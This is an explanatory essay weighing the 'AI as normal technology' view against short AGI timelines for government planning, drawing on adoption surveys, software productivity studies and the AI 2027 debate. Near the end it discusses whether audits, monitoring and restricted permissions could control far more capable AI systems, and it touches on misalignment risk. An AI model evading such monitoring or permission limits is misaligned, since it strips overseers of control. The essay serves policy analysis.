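# The "AI as normal technology" critique of government planning for AGI

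## What the normal technology view says, and what a government planning assumption is

Governments have to decide whether their budgets, laws and programmes should assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive within a few years. AGI means AI that can do most or all of the mental work that employers pay for, although definitions vary. Critics of that assumption often draw on *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay that Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI with electricity, as a powerful technology with uses across the whole economy. They expect its effects to arrive over decades because people, firms and institutions adapt slowly, and they think governments can manage it without drastic measures. They call this the normal technology view.

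The date matters because it determines which policies have time to work. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk for the magazine Persuasion, Narayanan said that if AI transformed the economy in a year or two, ordinary measures such as helping workers learn new skills would come too late, and a government could prepare only for mass joblessness. He expects the transformation to take decades, and wants governments to speed up ordinary policymaking rather than abandon it. But a government that planned for decades and got AGI in three years would have half-finished retraining courses and no plan for anything larger.

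### Planning assumptions, forecasts and contingency plans

A planning assumption is a statement about the future that a government treats as true when it sets budgets, writes laws or designs programmes. Emergency managers and soldiers use the term formally. On a training page, *Determine Planning Assumptions*, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) advises local public works departments to write down even obvious assumptions, such as that the hazards they have identified will occur, that outside help will be available and that staff will carry out their assigned duties. It also tells them to revisit the list from time to time. According to US military doctrine quoted in *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (Marshall, 2011), commanders make assumptions because they could not complete an estimate of the situation without them.

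A planning assumption need not be a forecast, which is a claim about how likely something is. A public works department assumes there will be a flood next year, though nobody there believes it is certain, because a flood plan that assumed dry weather would be useless. In *Business resilience planning assumptions* (2014), the UK government's guidance for companies preparing for emergencies, the Cabinet Office described a "reasonable worst case" for each kind of disruption and told readers that the document did not show how likely any of them was.

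Pandemic planning shows why the choice of planning assumption matters. In an article submitted to the trade journal Domestic Preparedness at the end of 2019, a critic complained that the US Department of Homeland Security had built its pandemic influenza scenario around 87,000 casualties, when experts' estimates ran to millions of deaths. A health service that buys masks and beds for 87,000 casualties has based its spending on that figure, whatever its officials privately believe about the odds. The critic wanted planners to lean towards the worst case. That is sound advice when preparing for a hazard that never comes does little damage, as with masks that expire unused. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some of the proposed preparations for AGI would leave society less safe, so a large part of the dispute is whether preparing for AGI resembles stocking masks.

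A contingency plan covers an event that the main plan does not assume. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* describes contingency plans as branches and sequels of the main campaign plan. Commanders prepare them in advance and follow them only if events call for it. Three hypothetical cases show how a forecast, a planning assumption and a contingency plan differ for AGI. An official who puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at one in five has made a forecast. A finance ministry that cuts its ten-year projection of income tax because it expects machines to do most office work soon has made a planning assumption. If the ministry instead drafts emergency tax measures, names the event that would trigger them and leaves its budget unchanged, it has a contingency plan.

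Many people who take AGI seriously do not ask governments to assume it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) starts from "a real possibility" of transformative AI within ten years, admits profound uncertainty about what such systems could do, and argues for keeping the government's options open. Narayanan and Kapoor accept some of this. They want policymakers to be better prepared to change course if AI's trajectory changes. Their May 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* also calls for early warning systems for recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. So they object mostly to AGI as a planning assumption, and much less to contingency plans.

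An assumption about AGI also needs a definition of AGI, because without one officials cannot tell when to revise the assumption. OpenAI's 2018 definition was "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* lists others. Dario Amodei, head of the developer Anthropic, described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested any system that can turn $100,000 into $1,000,000. A program might pass Suleyman's test by running one very profitable online shop and still be useless at most jobs.

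Narayanan and Kapoor object to OpenAI's definition for a different reason: they think it describes the state of the world rather than a property of the system. Whether an AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, and no laboratory test can settle that. They conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect, which would make it a poor trigger for action. Helen Toner (2026), in *The term AGI is almost useless*, advises anyone who expects a sudden change to name the milestone that will cause it, such as AI that carries out all AI research and development. Officials could at least look for such a milestone.

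### The essay's three claims

When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, they are describing AI today, predicting its foreseeable future, and prescribing how people should treat it. They describe present systems as tools and reject the picture of AI as a separate species with a will of its own. They also think that comparing AI to a humanlike intelligence misleads people about its effects on society.

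Their prediction depends on distinguishing four terms that people often use interchangeably. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads, often with changes to jobs, organisations and laws. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example that starts with language models, followed by a code editor built on them, then individuals who make simple apps with it, and finally "extreme personalization", presumably software that people make only for themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect delays at every step, so they expect the effects to take decades.

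One of the delays is called the capability-reliability gap, the difference between what a system can do at its best and what it does dependably enough for people to use it. Travel booking is the usual example. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three prominent opponents wrote that they would not be very surprised if AI systems still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

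The prescription is that people can and should keep control of AI, and that doing so requires neither drastic policy nor a scientific breakthrough. Much of the literature on AI risk concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across fields. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the idea incoherent as writers usually frame it, because intelligence does not lie on a single scale along which a machine could overtake everyone. They prefer to discuss capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power, the ability to change one's environment. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, but argue that people decide how much power a capable system gets through permissions, checks and oversight.

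"AI as Normal Technology" is presented as a statement of a worldview rather than a defence of a proposition, and it does not answer opposing arguments point by point. It describes the future it presents as the median outcome, but gives no probabilities. It also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that the subject involves classified capabilities and needs a separate analysis. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to apply the view to a whole government, because the essay gives a defence ministry almost no direct help in deciding whether to plan for AGI.

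### The restatement of September 2025

Five months later, Narayanan and Kapoor summarised their core argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that a long causal chain lies between a rise in AI capability and any effect on society. Benefits and harms appear when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, which gives individuals, organisations and policymakers many opportunities to shape the outcome. For instance, a hospital can refuse a diagnostic tool, and a regulator can set conditions for its use. Many limits on AI are also external to the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

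The normal technology view holds that AI's effects will be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly. The authors therefore found it strange that interest in the original essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and the model disappointed many users. In their eyes, neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change how many people accept the view.

They also call the restated thesis "a very weak claim", and many readers find it almost tautological. Nearly everyone can agree that a chain of some length runs from capability to impact, but a government needs to know how long the chain is and whether AI itself could shorten it. The restatement gives no figure. The estimate of decades comes from the history of electricity, computers and the internet, and from the evidence so far on how people and firms use AI. If that evidence turns out to be a poor guide, a finance ministry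 could fully accept the restatement and still expect upheaval within one parliament.

### What "normal" does not mean

"AI as Normal Technology" expects AI to have large effects that are hard to foresee, though many readers take "normal" to mean that AI will matter little or that its effects are easy to predict. The essay compares AI with electricity in its second sentence, and Narayanan and Kapoor place their own expectations for its effect on work towards the aggressive end of the range among economists. In the September guide, they wrote that the social effects of AI three to five years out are "anyone's guess", even if capabilities stood still. They conclude that institutions will have to react quickly to effects that nobody predicted.

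The journalist Derek Thompson noted in May 2026 that, by the standards of railways and oil, it is normal for a new technology to inflate financial bubbles, create monopolies that governments must rein in, and displace some jobs while creating others. Some readers think Narayanan and Kapoor chose the wrong word. One worried, in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, that the view, properly understood, allows for gradual progress to systems that replace people in much of what they do, and could not see what was normal about that. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede the point, saying that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been the better title but would not have signalled their opposition to treating AI as exceptional.

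### The opposing view

People with short timelines expect AGI, or something close to it, within a few years. Their best-known text is AI 2027, a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027, published by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues two weeks before the normal technology essay. They expect AI companies to automate AI research, and progress then to accelerate until the usual obstacles stop mattering. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, puts the start of this process 2 to 10 years away. The scenario's 2027 date was earlier than their own median estimates, which have since moved later. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to 2030, Larsen's from 2031 to 2033, and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. These dates are for "strong AGI", which the joint statement in Asterisk describes as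 AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as the best of them, but faster and cheaper.

The same statement contains more agreement than the titles suggest. Kokotajlo and his colleagues accept that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, their view will have failed or lost its use. This is a fair test, but a government that had planned on the normal technology view would get the result only after losing the years in which it could have prepared. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, and that this becomes more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement.

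### From a worldview to government policy

The April 2025 essay is about AI and society at large. It has a part on policy, but the criticism that governments are wrong to plan for AGI comes partly from other people and partly from the authors' later writing, including *AGI is not a milestone*. That piece argues that if a company announces it has built AGI, policymakers learn nothing from the announcement about what to do, and that governments should concentrate on the safe and productive spread of AI, including the AI that already exists.

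"AI as Normal Technology" contrasts resilience with nonproliferation as policy approaches. Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand, limit and recover from harm, whatever the source. Nonproliferation means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The choice between them depends heavily on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

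In May 2026 they introduced the term "extraordinary intervention" in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The paper is a reply to Thompson, who agrees with them that AI will affect jobs slowly but thinks its dangers justify unusual measures. They propose that an intervention is extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

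The law professor Paul Ohm pushed the argument further in a June 2026 review for Jotwell. He read Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that safety laws aimed at AGI would be premature, since anything lawmakers do now would miss its target. He supports this reading with a passage saying that society can prepare better for what comes next once a certain scenario has arrived. Ohm's quotation gives that scenario as superintelligence, but the original refers to the world of advanced but controllable AI that the essay describes. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore begin preparing much earlier than Ohm's wording suggests.

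Ohm also values the word "normal" because it puts the burden of proof on those who say that AI will be unlike every earlier technology. This is a reasonable rule for debate, but it needs more support as a rule for planning. Emergency planners weigh the cost of preparing for a flood that never comes against the harm of being caught without a plan, whichever side has the burden of proof.

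## Why slow adoption would delay AI's effects

A government can safely put off preparing for AGI only if something reliably holds back AI's effects once the technology exists. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that speed limits do this at each of the four stages between a new method and a changed economy: invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. A delay at one stage holds up the stages after it.

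Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rests on the three stages after invention. They say it would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, including through AI that does AI research. Invention does have limits, though. Researchers need expensive hardware, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the field crowds around fashionable ideas, as it did when it neglected neural networks for decades.

### Turning a method into a product

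Developers find a product's flaws by watching it fail, and they cannot let it fail often when failures hurt people. The game-playing program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after only a few hours of playing against itself, because losing a game harmed no one. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated trials. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software. This took over two decades because companies could safely expand to only a limited number of cars and harder roads in each round.

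Safety probably does not account for all of those twenty years. For much of the period, the methods for recognising pedestrians and predicting traffic were also inadequate, which is a delay in invention. A company that starts today with much better models would avoid some of that delay.

The essay's medical example is a tool from Epic, a company that sells health-records software. The tool warned doctors that a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

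Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that errors of this kind are hard to see in complex models, and that organisations are right to be wary of using such models for serious decisions about people. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which supervises medical devices, add to the delay.

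The sepsis tool, though, is rather weak evidence that institutions test AI tools for long enough before adopting them. Hospitals were already using it, and it performed badly there before the check that should have slowed its adoption. The case is good evidence that institutions should test such tools for longer.

Two further limits apply even where a mistake would not be fatal. The first is that much of what an organisation knows exists only in its employees' heads. An insurer may never have written down how it treats a difficult long-standing client, for example, so a model cannot learn this from documents. Developers therefore have to learn sector by sector, and sometimes firm by firm, while worries about privacy stop firms from pooling their data. The second limit is the burden of running experiments in the real world. An AI system might design a promising heart drug in an afternoon,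 but somebody still has to give it to patients and wait for the results. Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to refuse any rapid expansion of such experiments, and they think that refusal would be right.

### Reorganising the work

Once a product exists, people have to change their habits to use it, and organisations have to adapt too. The essay's main historical case is the electrification of factories, which it takes from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity spread through industry with little effect on measured productivity.

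A steam-powered factory drove its machines from one engine through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand near the shafts. Owners who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but changed nothing else gained little. The large gains came when they laid out the whole factory around the production line, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and hiring and training them differently. Industries learned what worked by trial and error. An insurer that gives its claims staff a chatbot but changes nothing else may similarly gain little.

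One objection is that chatbots need no new buildings, because they reach people through phones and laptops they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that even when a tool is available, people still need time to change how they work and to learn what can go wrong. This is true, but individuals change their habits in months or a few years. The rest of a forty-year delay would have to come from organisations and laws, and the evidence that these take decades to change is mostly historical. These limits on adoption also apply mainly to those who answer to customers and regulators, while criminals who use AI face few of them.

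### Why benchmark scores can rise faster than usefulness

People who expect AGI soon often point to the rapid rise in scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that benchmarks measure progress in methods, and that readers mistake this for progress in applications. Their example is the report that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. The exam emphasizes knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving, and tests few of the practical skills lawyers need.

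Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its users think it measures. It is worse in AI because benchmarks tend to leave out the work that matters most. A computer can only score questions that have a clear right answer, such as which area of law a legal request belongs to. Automating court filings would change the legal profession far more, but drafting one has no clear right answer, since two good lawyers may disagree about strategy.

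Forecasts have the same fault. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defines parity as performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer studies in which professionals do realistic work with and without AI. When they wrote in April 2025, such studies generally showed modest benefits, and AI helped people do their jobs more than it replaced them.

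The argument explains why a benchmark score overstates what a system can do at work. It does not show that usefulness at work is flat or rising slowly, because scores and usefulness can both grow rapidly even with a wide gap between them. Only direct measurements of work can show how fast usefulness is growing.

### Why no single threshold would bring sudden effects

*AGI is not a milestone* applies the same reasoning to the day a company announces AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast that day with the first atomic explosion. The bomb had clearly worked, and its use helped end the war quickly. They expect no clear line between AGI and the systems just before it, and they expect the economy to look the same the day after the announcement.

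Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that could search the web and use software tools while it reasoned. They imagine a far more competent version with the same design, which always finds the right web page and can download and run any program it needs. It would play chess better than any human by downloading a chess engine, and it would arguably meet some definitions of AGI. But it still could not learn a new skill from experience until its developer retrained it, and they expect that it would fail badly at many ordinary tasks.

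Proponents of the "AI as normal technology" view also think that the threshold for AGI shifts as machines improve. When machines take over a task, its price falls, and people move to work that machines cannot yet do. A definition of AGI based on "economically valuable work" then covers different work than before. For the same reason, proponents doubt that AGI would cause sudden mass unemployment.

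For a single task, however, thresholds do exist. A travel agent program that books the wrong flight one time in ten is useless, but if it erred only one time in ten thousand, it could replace a booking clerk. Somewhere between those error rates, a firm would start buying it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but argue that different sectors will cross their thresholds at very different times, so the economy as a whole will change gradually.

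Whether AI would affect sectors at different times depends on how much the sectors have in common. Engineers had to fit electric motors to each industry separately, but a new language model becomes available to law firms, hospitals and software companies in the same week. If the same weakness, such as the inability to learn on the job, is holding back many kinds of work, then one advance could make AI capable of that work in many sectors at once. Those sectors would still have to reorganise afterwards, so the case against a sudden shock ultimately depends on how slowly organisations adopt AI. A good deal of evidence on that has appeared since 2024.

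### How many people use AI, and for how much of their work

The essay's main figure on current adoption is now out of date. In August 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 for *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) and found that 39.4% used generative AI. But most used it lightly, and they estimated that it assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of all work hours.

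The researchers estimated AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of work hours in which people used it, 0.5% to 3.5%, by 25%, the median gain in five randomised studies. By this estimate, AI would have raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. In a 40-hour week, that averages 12 to 84 minutes of AI use per worker and a gain worth 3 to 21 minutes. They warned that results from small experiments might not hold across the economy.

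A revised version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* raises the estimates, giving a range of 1% to 5% of work hours for late 2024. The same team has continued the survey, and its latest results appear in Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* and a quarterly data series by Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*.

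| United States, ages 18 to 64 | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% (August 2024) | 62% (May 2026) | Equitable Growth |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 33% (August 2024) | 45% (May 2026) | Equitable Growth |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% (third quarter of 2024) | 39.2% (second quarter of 2026) | The FRED Blog |
| Work hours in which AI assisted | 4.1% (about late 2024) | 6.3% (second quarter of 2026) | The FRED Blog |
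| Work hours saved | 1.41% (fourth quarter of 2024) | 2.17% (second quarter of 2026) | Bick and colleagues |

The team has revised its estimate of adult use of generative AI in August 2024 from 39.4% to 45%, so comparing the essay's figure with the latest 62% overstates the growth. Use has spread quickly even on the revised figures, but the essay is still right that the number of users is a poor measure of AI's effects. Although most adults now use generative AI, it saves about one working hour in 46.

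The share of American working hours saved by AI rose by about half a percentage point a year. If it keeps rising by that amount, it will reach a tenth in about 2041, which would suit a government that plans for decades. But the same rise also amounts to proportional growth of about a third a year, and at that rate the share will reach a tenth in about 2031. Seven quarterly readings are too few to show whether the growth is linear or exponential, and the most recent quarter showed almost no growth.

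The hours saved are also guesses, because respondents estimate how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, and few people know that precisely. The survey has no question about what they did with the time. A survey of workers also misses jobs that firms have handed over entirely to software. The number of users is uncertain too. In a Federal Reserve household survey from October 2025, one in four workers had used generative AI on the job (Washington Times, 2026), a smaller share than Bick's team had found using it in a single week a year earlier.

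*What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, by the same team (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), draws on four survey waves in which nearly 14,000 workers identified the tasks they do in their jobs and those for which they regularly use AI. In four out of five occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but its use never exceeds 70% among the people who do a given task. The researchers call this adoption widespread but shallow.

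Some of the gaps in adoption are where Narayanan and Kapoor would expect them. According to Equitable Growth, 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, against the 61% predicted from the content of their work, and the researchers point to privacy rules and the consequences of errors. Employers also affect adoption. In the 2024 survey by Bick and colleagues, 82.9% of workers whose employer encouraged AI use said they used it, compared with 7.1% of workers who reported no encouragement. Some of that difference must come from employers who encourage what their staff already do. Still, *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) also links the large differences in adoption between the United States and Europe partly to how firms manage their staff.

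The team also found evidence that use will deepen. People who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, and people whose jobs suit it are also more likely to use it at home. Bick and colleagues think that workers make a one-time effort to learn the tool and then apply it more widely. If so, use in 2026 is shallow partly because many people are new to it.

In 2024, surveys of companies found much lower AI use than surveys of workers did. When the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI, 3.7% said yes in December 2023 and 5.4% in February 2024. Six months later, 28% of employed people in the survey by Bick and colleagues said they used generative AI at work. The researchers found that differences between large and small firms were far too small to explain the gap, and inferred that employees were using AI in firms that had not officially adopted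 it. A firm also counts as a user whether it has rebuilt its business around AI or bought one subscription, so the number of firms using AI is a poor measure of how deeply they use it.

### Software as a test case

Software development is the best test of the chain, because programmers adopted AI early and nearly every step of their work leaves a record. They save changes in bundles called commits, ask colleagues to review and merge them through a pull request, and then ship a release to users.

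In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with someone similarly active in the same week one year earlier, because many apparent non-users at the time of the study were probably using AI privately. Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised commits by about 40%. AI agents carry out whole tasks of several steps. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the rise to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%.

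To explain the decline, they model each stage as a combination of what the stage below supplies and human effort. Two numbers describe how the inputs combine: a weight of 0.75 on the supply from below, and an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the human work it needs. With both inputs set to 1 before AI arrives, the standard formula gives the output of a stage as

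Y = (0.75 × X⁻³ + 0.25 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the supply from below and H is human effort. The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. Line-completion tools multiplied lines of code by about 3.28. If H stays at 1, the formula gives Y ≈ 1.54, a 54% rise in the number of files that developers change, and the measured rise was 51%. Now let X grow without limit. The first term vanishes and Y stops at about 1.59. An infinite supply of code would raise the output of the next stage by only 59%, as long as people put in the same effort.

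This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect of the whole economy, but it also shows how they could be wrong. The ceiling exists only while people supply H. Demirer and colleagues fitted the model to line-completion tools. When they applied it to agents that work alongside programmers, the real effects on files, commits and pull requests were well above the predictions. They think the effects were larger because agents also take over later parts of the work, and that the gap between code written and software shipped may narrow as AI improves.

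The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps are poor or people have not found them. They also had no data on the software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

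*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers part of that gap, using internal records from one mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The researchers tracked 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, with colleagues whose use had not changed as a control. Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. After removing the effects of changes common to all developers in a given month, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

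That estimate is uncertain. Two alternative methods, which compare each developer only with colleagues who had not yet started, gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with practice. In their results, there was a jump of about 12% when a developer started, and most of the gain came over the following months.

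Some of this supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The firm didn't limit its staff's use of AI tools, and its management wanted the change. He and colleagues therefore treat their result as an upper bound for the industry, and reaching it still took ten months. In code from before 2022, the gain was about 12% and could have been due to chance, while in newer code it was 44%. Most large organisations, including governments, run on old code.

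But the same firm removed a human bottleneck in less than a year. As pull requests multiplied, each reviewer's load doubled, and the firm turned to automated review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes afterwards, though this is a crude measure, and worse code could take years to cause trouble. Even so, the firm reorganised one of its central safeguards around AI far faster than the comparison with electrification would suggest.

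Older evidence for slow gains has also weakened. A randomised trial by the research group METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025, and sceptics cited it widely. When METR (2026) ran a new experiment, more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which biased the results against AI. METR called the new data unreliable but thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than before.

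### Revenue

AI developers' revenue is harder to reconcile with slow diffusion than any of these surveys, because businesses do not usually spend billions of dollars on tools they don't use. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent income over a full year, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026).

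Revenue measures what customers spend, though, and spending can grow much faster than output. At the software firm studied by He and colleagues, the monthly bill for one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7. The tool's cost per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold. A finance ministry that used AI companies' revenue to measure productivity would badly overestimate how much AI had changed the economy. The bill is still small next to a programmer's salary, so the firm may well have found it worth paying.

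### What "slow" would have to mean

Nobody can test a forecast of "decades" without knowing which effects it covers and how large they must be. If Narayanan and Kapoor meant that few people would try AI, they would already be wrong. According to Bick and colleagues, 39.5% of American adults used generative AI two years after its first mass-market product, while the internet took two years to reach 20% and the personal computer took three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer was expensive and a chatbot is often free, and that few early users of AI used it for long. At work, people had adopted AI only about as fast as the PC.

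Hours saved would be a fairer test, because they reflect how much people use AI as well as how many people use it. For example, a claim that AI will save less than a tenth of American working hours before 2035 would hold under the straight-line projection but fail by about 2031 under the proportional one. Figures for 2027 and 2028 should already show which projection is more accurate.

The normal technology view also implies that AI's effects will stay slow even when capabilities jump. If that is wrong, a jump in capability should soon increase the amount of work AI does. So far this has not happened nationally. Developers released several generations of models between late 2024 and mid-2026, but the quarterly figure for hours saved rose slowly and fell once. Evidence from software conflicts. Demirer and colleagues found that effects on programmers' output followed the timing of major model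 launches. A second study, by He and colleagues, could not separate the effect of launches from a general rise in use, and it found an equally large effect when it tested a month without a launch.

A labour ministry that needs six years to set up a retraining scheme would not be ready for a change that arrives in 2031, even if historians later describe that change as slow.

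## The reply that AI will speed up its own development

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project bases its main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the argument that the companies that build AI can change how they work in months, while hospitals and insurers may need decades to reorganise around it. The group expects recursive self-improvement to take hold within 2 to 10 years and eventually produce systems that can overcome the obstacles behind Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change.

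The reply depends on the claims that AI can greatly speed up AI research and that the resulting systems could overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, such as drug trials, court procedures and old factories. If research sped up but the outside obstacles remained, a finance ministry might see little change in its tax receipts for years. In 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators published a good deal about the speed of research, but the claim about outside obstacles still rests mostly on argument.

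### Six objections to the normal technology view

The AI Futures Project disputes six of the essay's claims, beginning with slow adoption. It objects that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, when the boldest users determine the pace of adoption. A hospital has to buy a sepsis tool, connect it to patient records and train staff before using it, but a doctor needs only a phone to ask ChatGPT about a treatment plan. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

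In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The two surveys evidently counted different things, and a health ministry can't learn from either figure how often the advice changed a patient's treatment.

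The group's forecast depends on fast adoption mainly by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and can use a new model before they sell it. For armed forces, the group cites contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay, so it doesn't answer this point. The group accepts that industry will move more slowly, because it has to build robots and refit factories.

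The group disputes the claim that AI progress has speed limits by pointing out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It thinks self-driving cars took two decades because the software needed far more examples than a teenager does. If future systems learn from fewer examples, the twenty-year delay is a poor guide to them. A reader who had taught adults to ride motorcycles objected in the comments that learners seem to have much of the skill already, since they steer correctly through a bend without anyone explaining the counterintuitive movement required. Evolution may have given humans a head start that a machine lacks. This objection weakens the driving example more than the group's argument, because an AI system might get a similar head start from its earlier training.

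Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment but disagrees about the speed. Exponential growth is also gradual, but it can still be too fast for a government that revises its plans every five years.

The group answers the charge that superintelligence is an incoherent idea by comparing intelligence to size. People can argue about whether a long, thin snake is larger than a human, but nobody doubts that a jumbo jet is. Scott Alexander makes the same point about language models in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He writes that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, and that his argument requires only that models keep improving in this sense until they pass humans.

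It is still unclear how much a more intelligent system could do. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will clearly beat trained teams of people at forecasting elections, because the outcomes depend so much on chance. The AI Futures Project accepts that forecasting accuracy has a limit but sees no reason to think today's best humans have reached it, given how much forecasting has improved since the 1980s. Narayanan and Kapoor say this misreads them, because they count tools, including AI, as part of human ability. Neither side has shown where the limit is, and the AI Futures Project admits that it could be anywhere, including at the level of today's forecasters.

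The group agrees that audits, monitoring and restricted permissions would help control AI systems about as capable as people. It doubts these measures would work on far more capable systems, and compares them to security habits that stop an ordinary criminal but not a national intelligence service. So it also wants work on alignment, which means giving AI systems goals that match what people intend.

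The group's remaining objections concern policy under uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if research might yet show that it is zero. They include catastrophic misalignment in this class but not nuclear war. The group replies that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The group adds that a danger 25 or 50 years away can still justify some basic preparation now. A government could accept both points without assuming in its plans that AGI is near.

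### Whether a laboratory can build advanced AI alone

In *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts analysis of the normal technology essay, Steve Newman traces this dispute to an unstated question about whether AI can keep improving without lessons from real-world use. In the AI 2027 scenario, researchers develop superintelligence in relative isolation. In the normal technology view, each much better version depends on lessons from using the previous one. If this view is right, faster laboratory research would do little to speed up AI development.

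Programming is the strongest case for AI progress inside the laboratory, because a computer can run code and immediately check whether it works. Newman mentions the suggestion that a system with superhuman programming skills may also have acquired general abilities that would let it advance in other fields without much feedback. He also considers gains from scale. A company might copy its best AI engineer a million times, or have AI monitor every training experiment and stop the weak ones early to free computing power for the rest. Neither idea requires superhuman insight, but both assume that the systems work with little human supervision, and companies and governments can decide whether to allow that.

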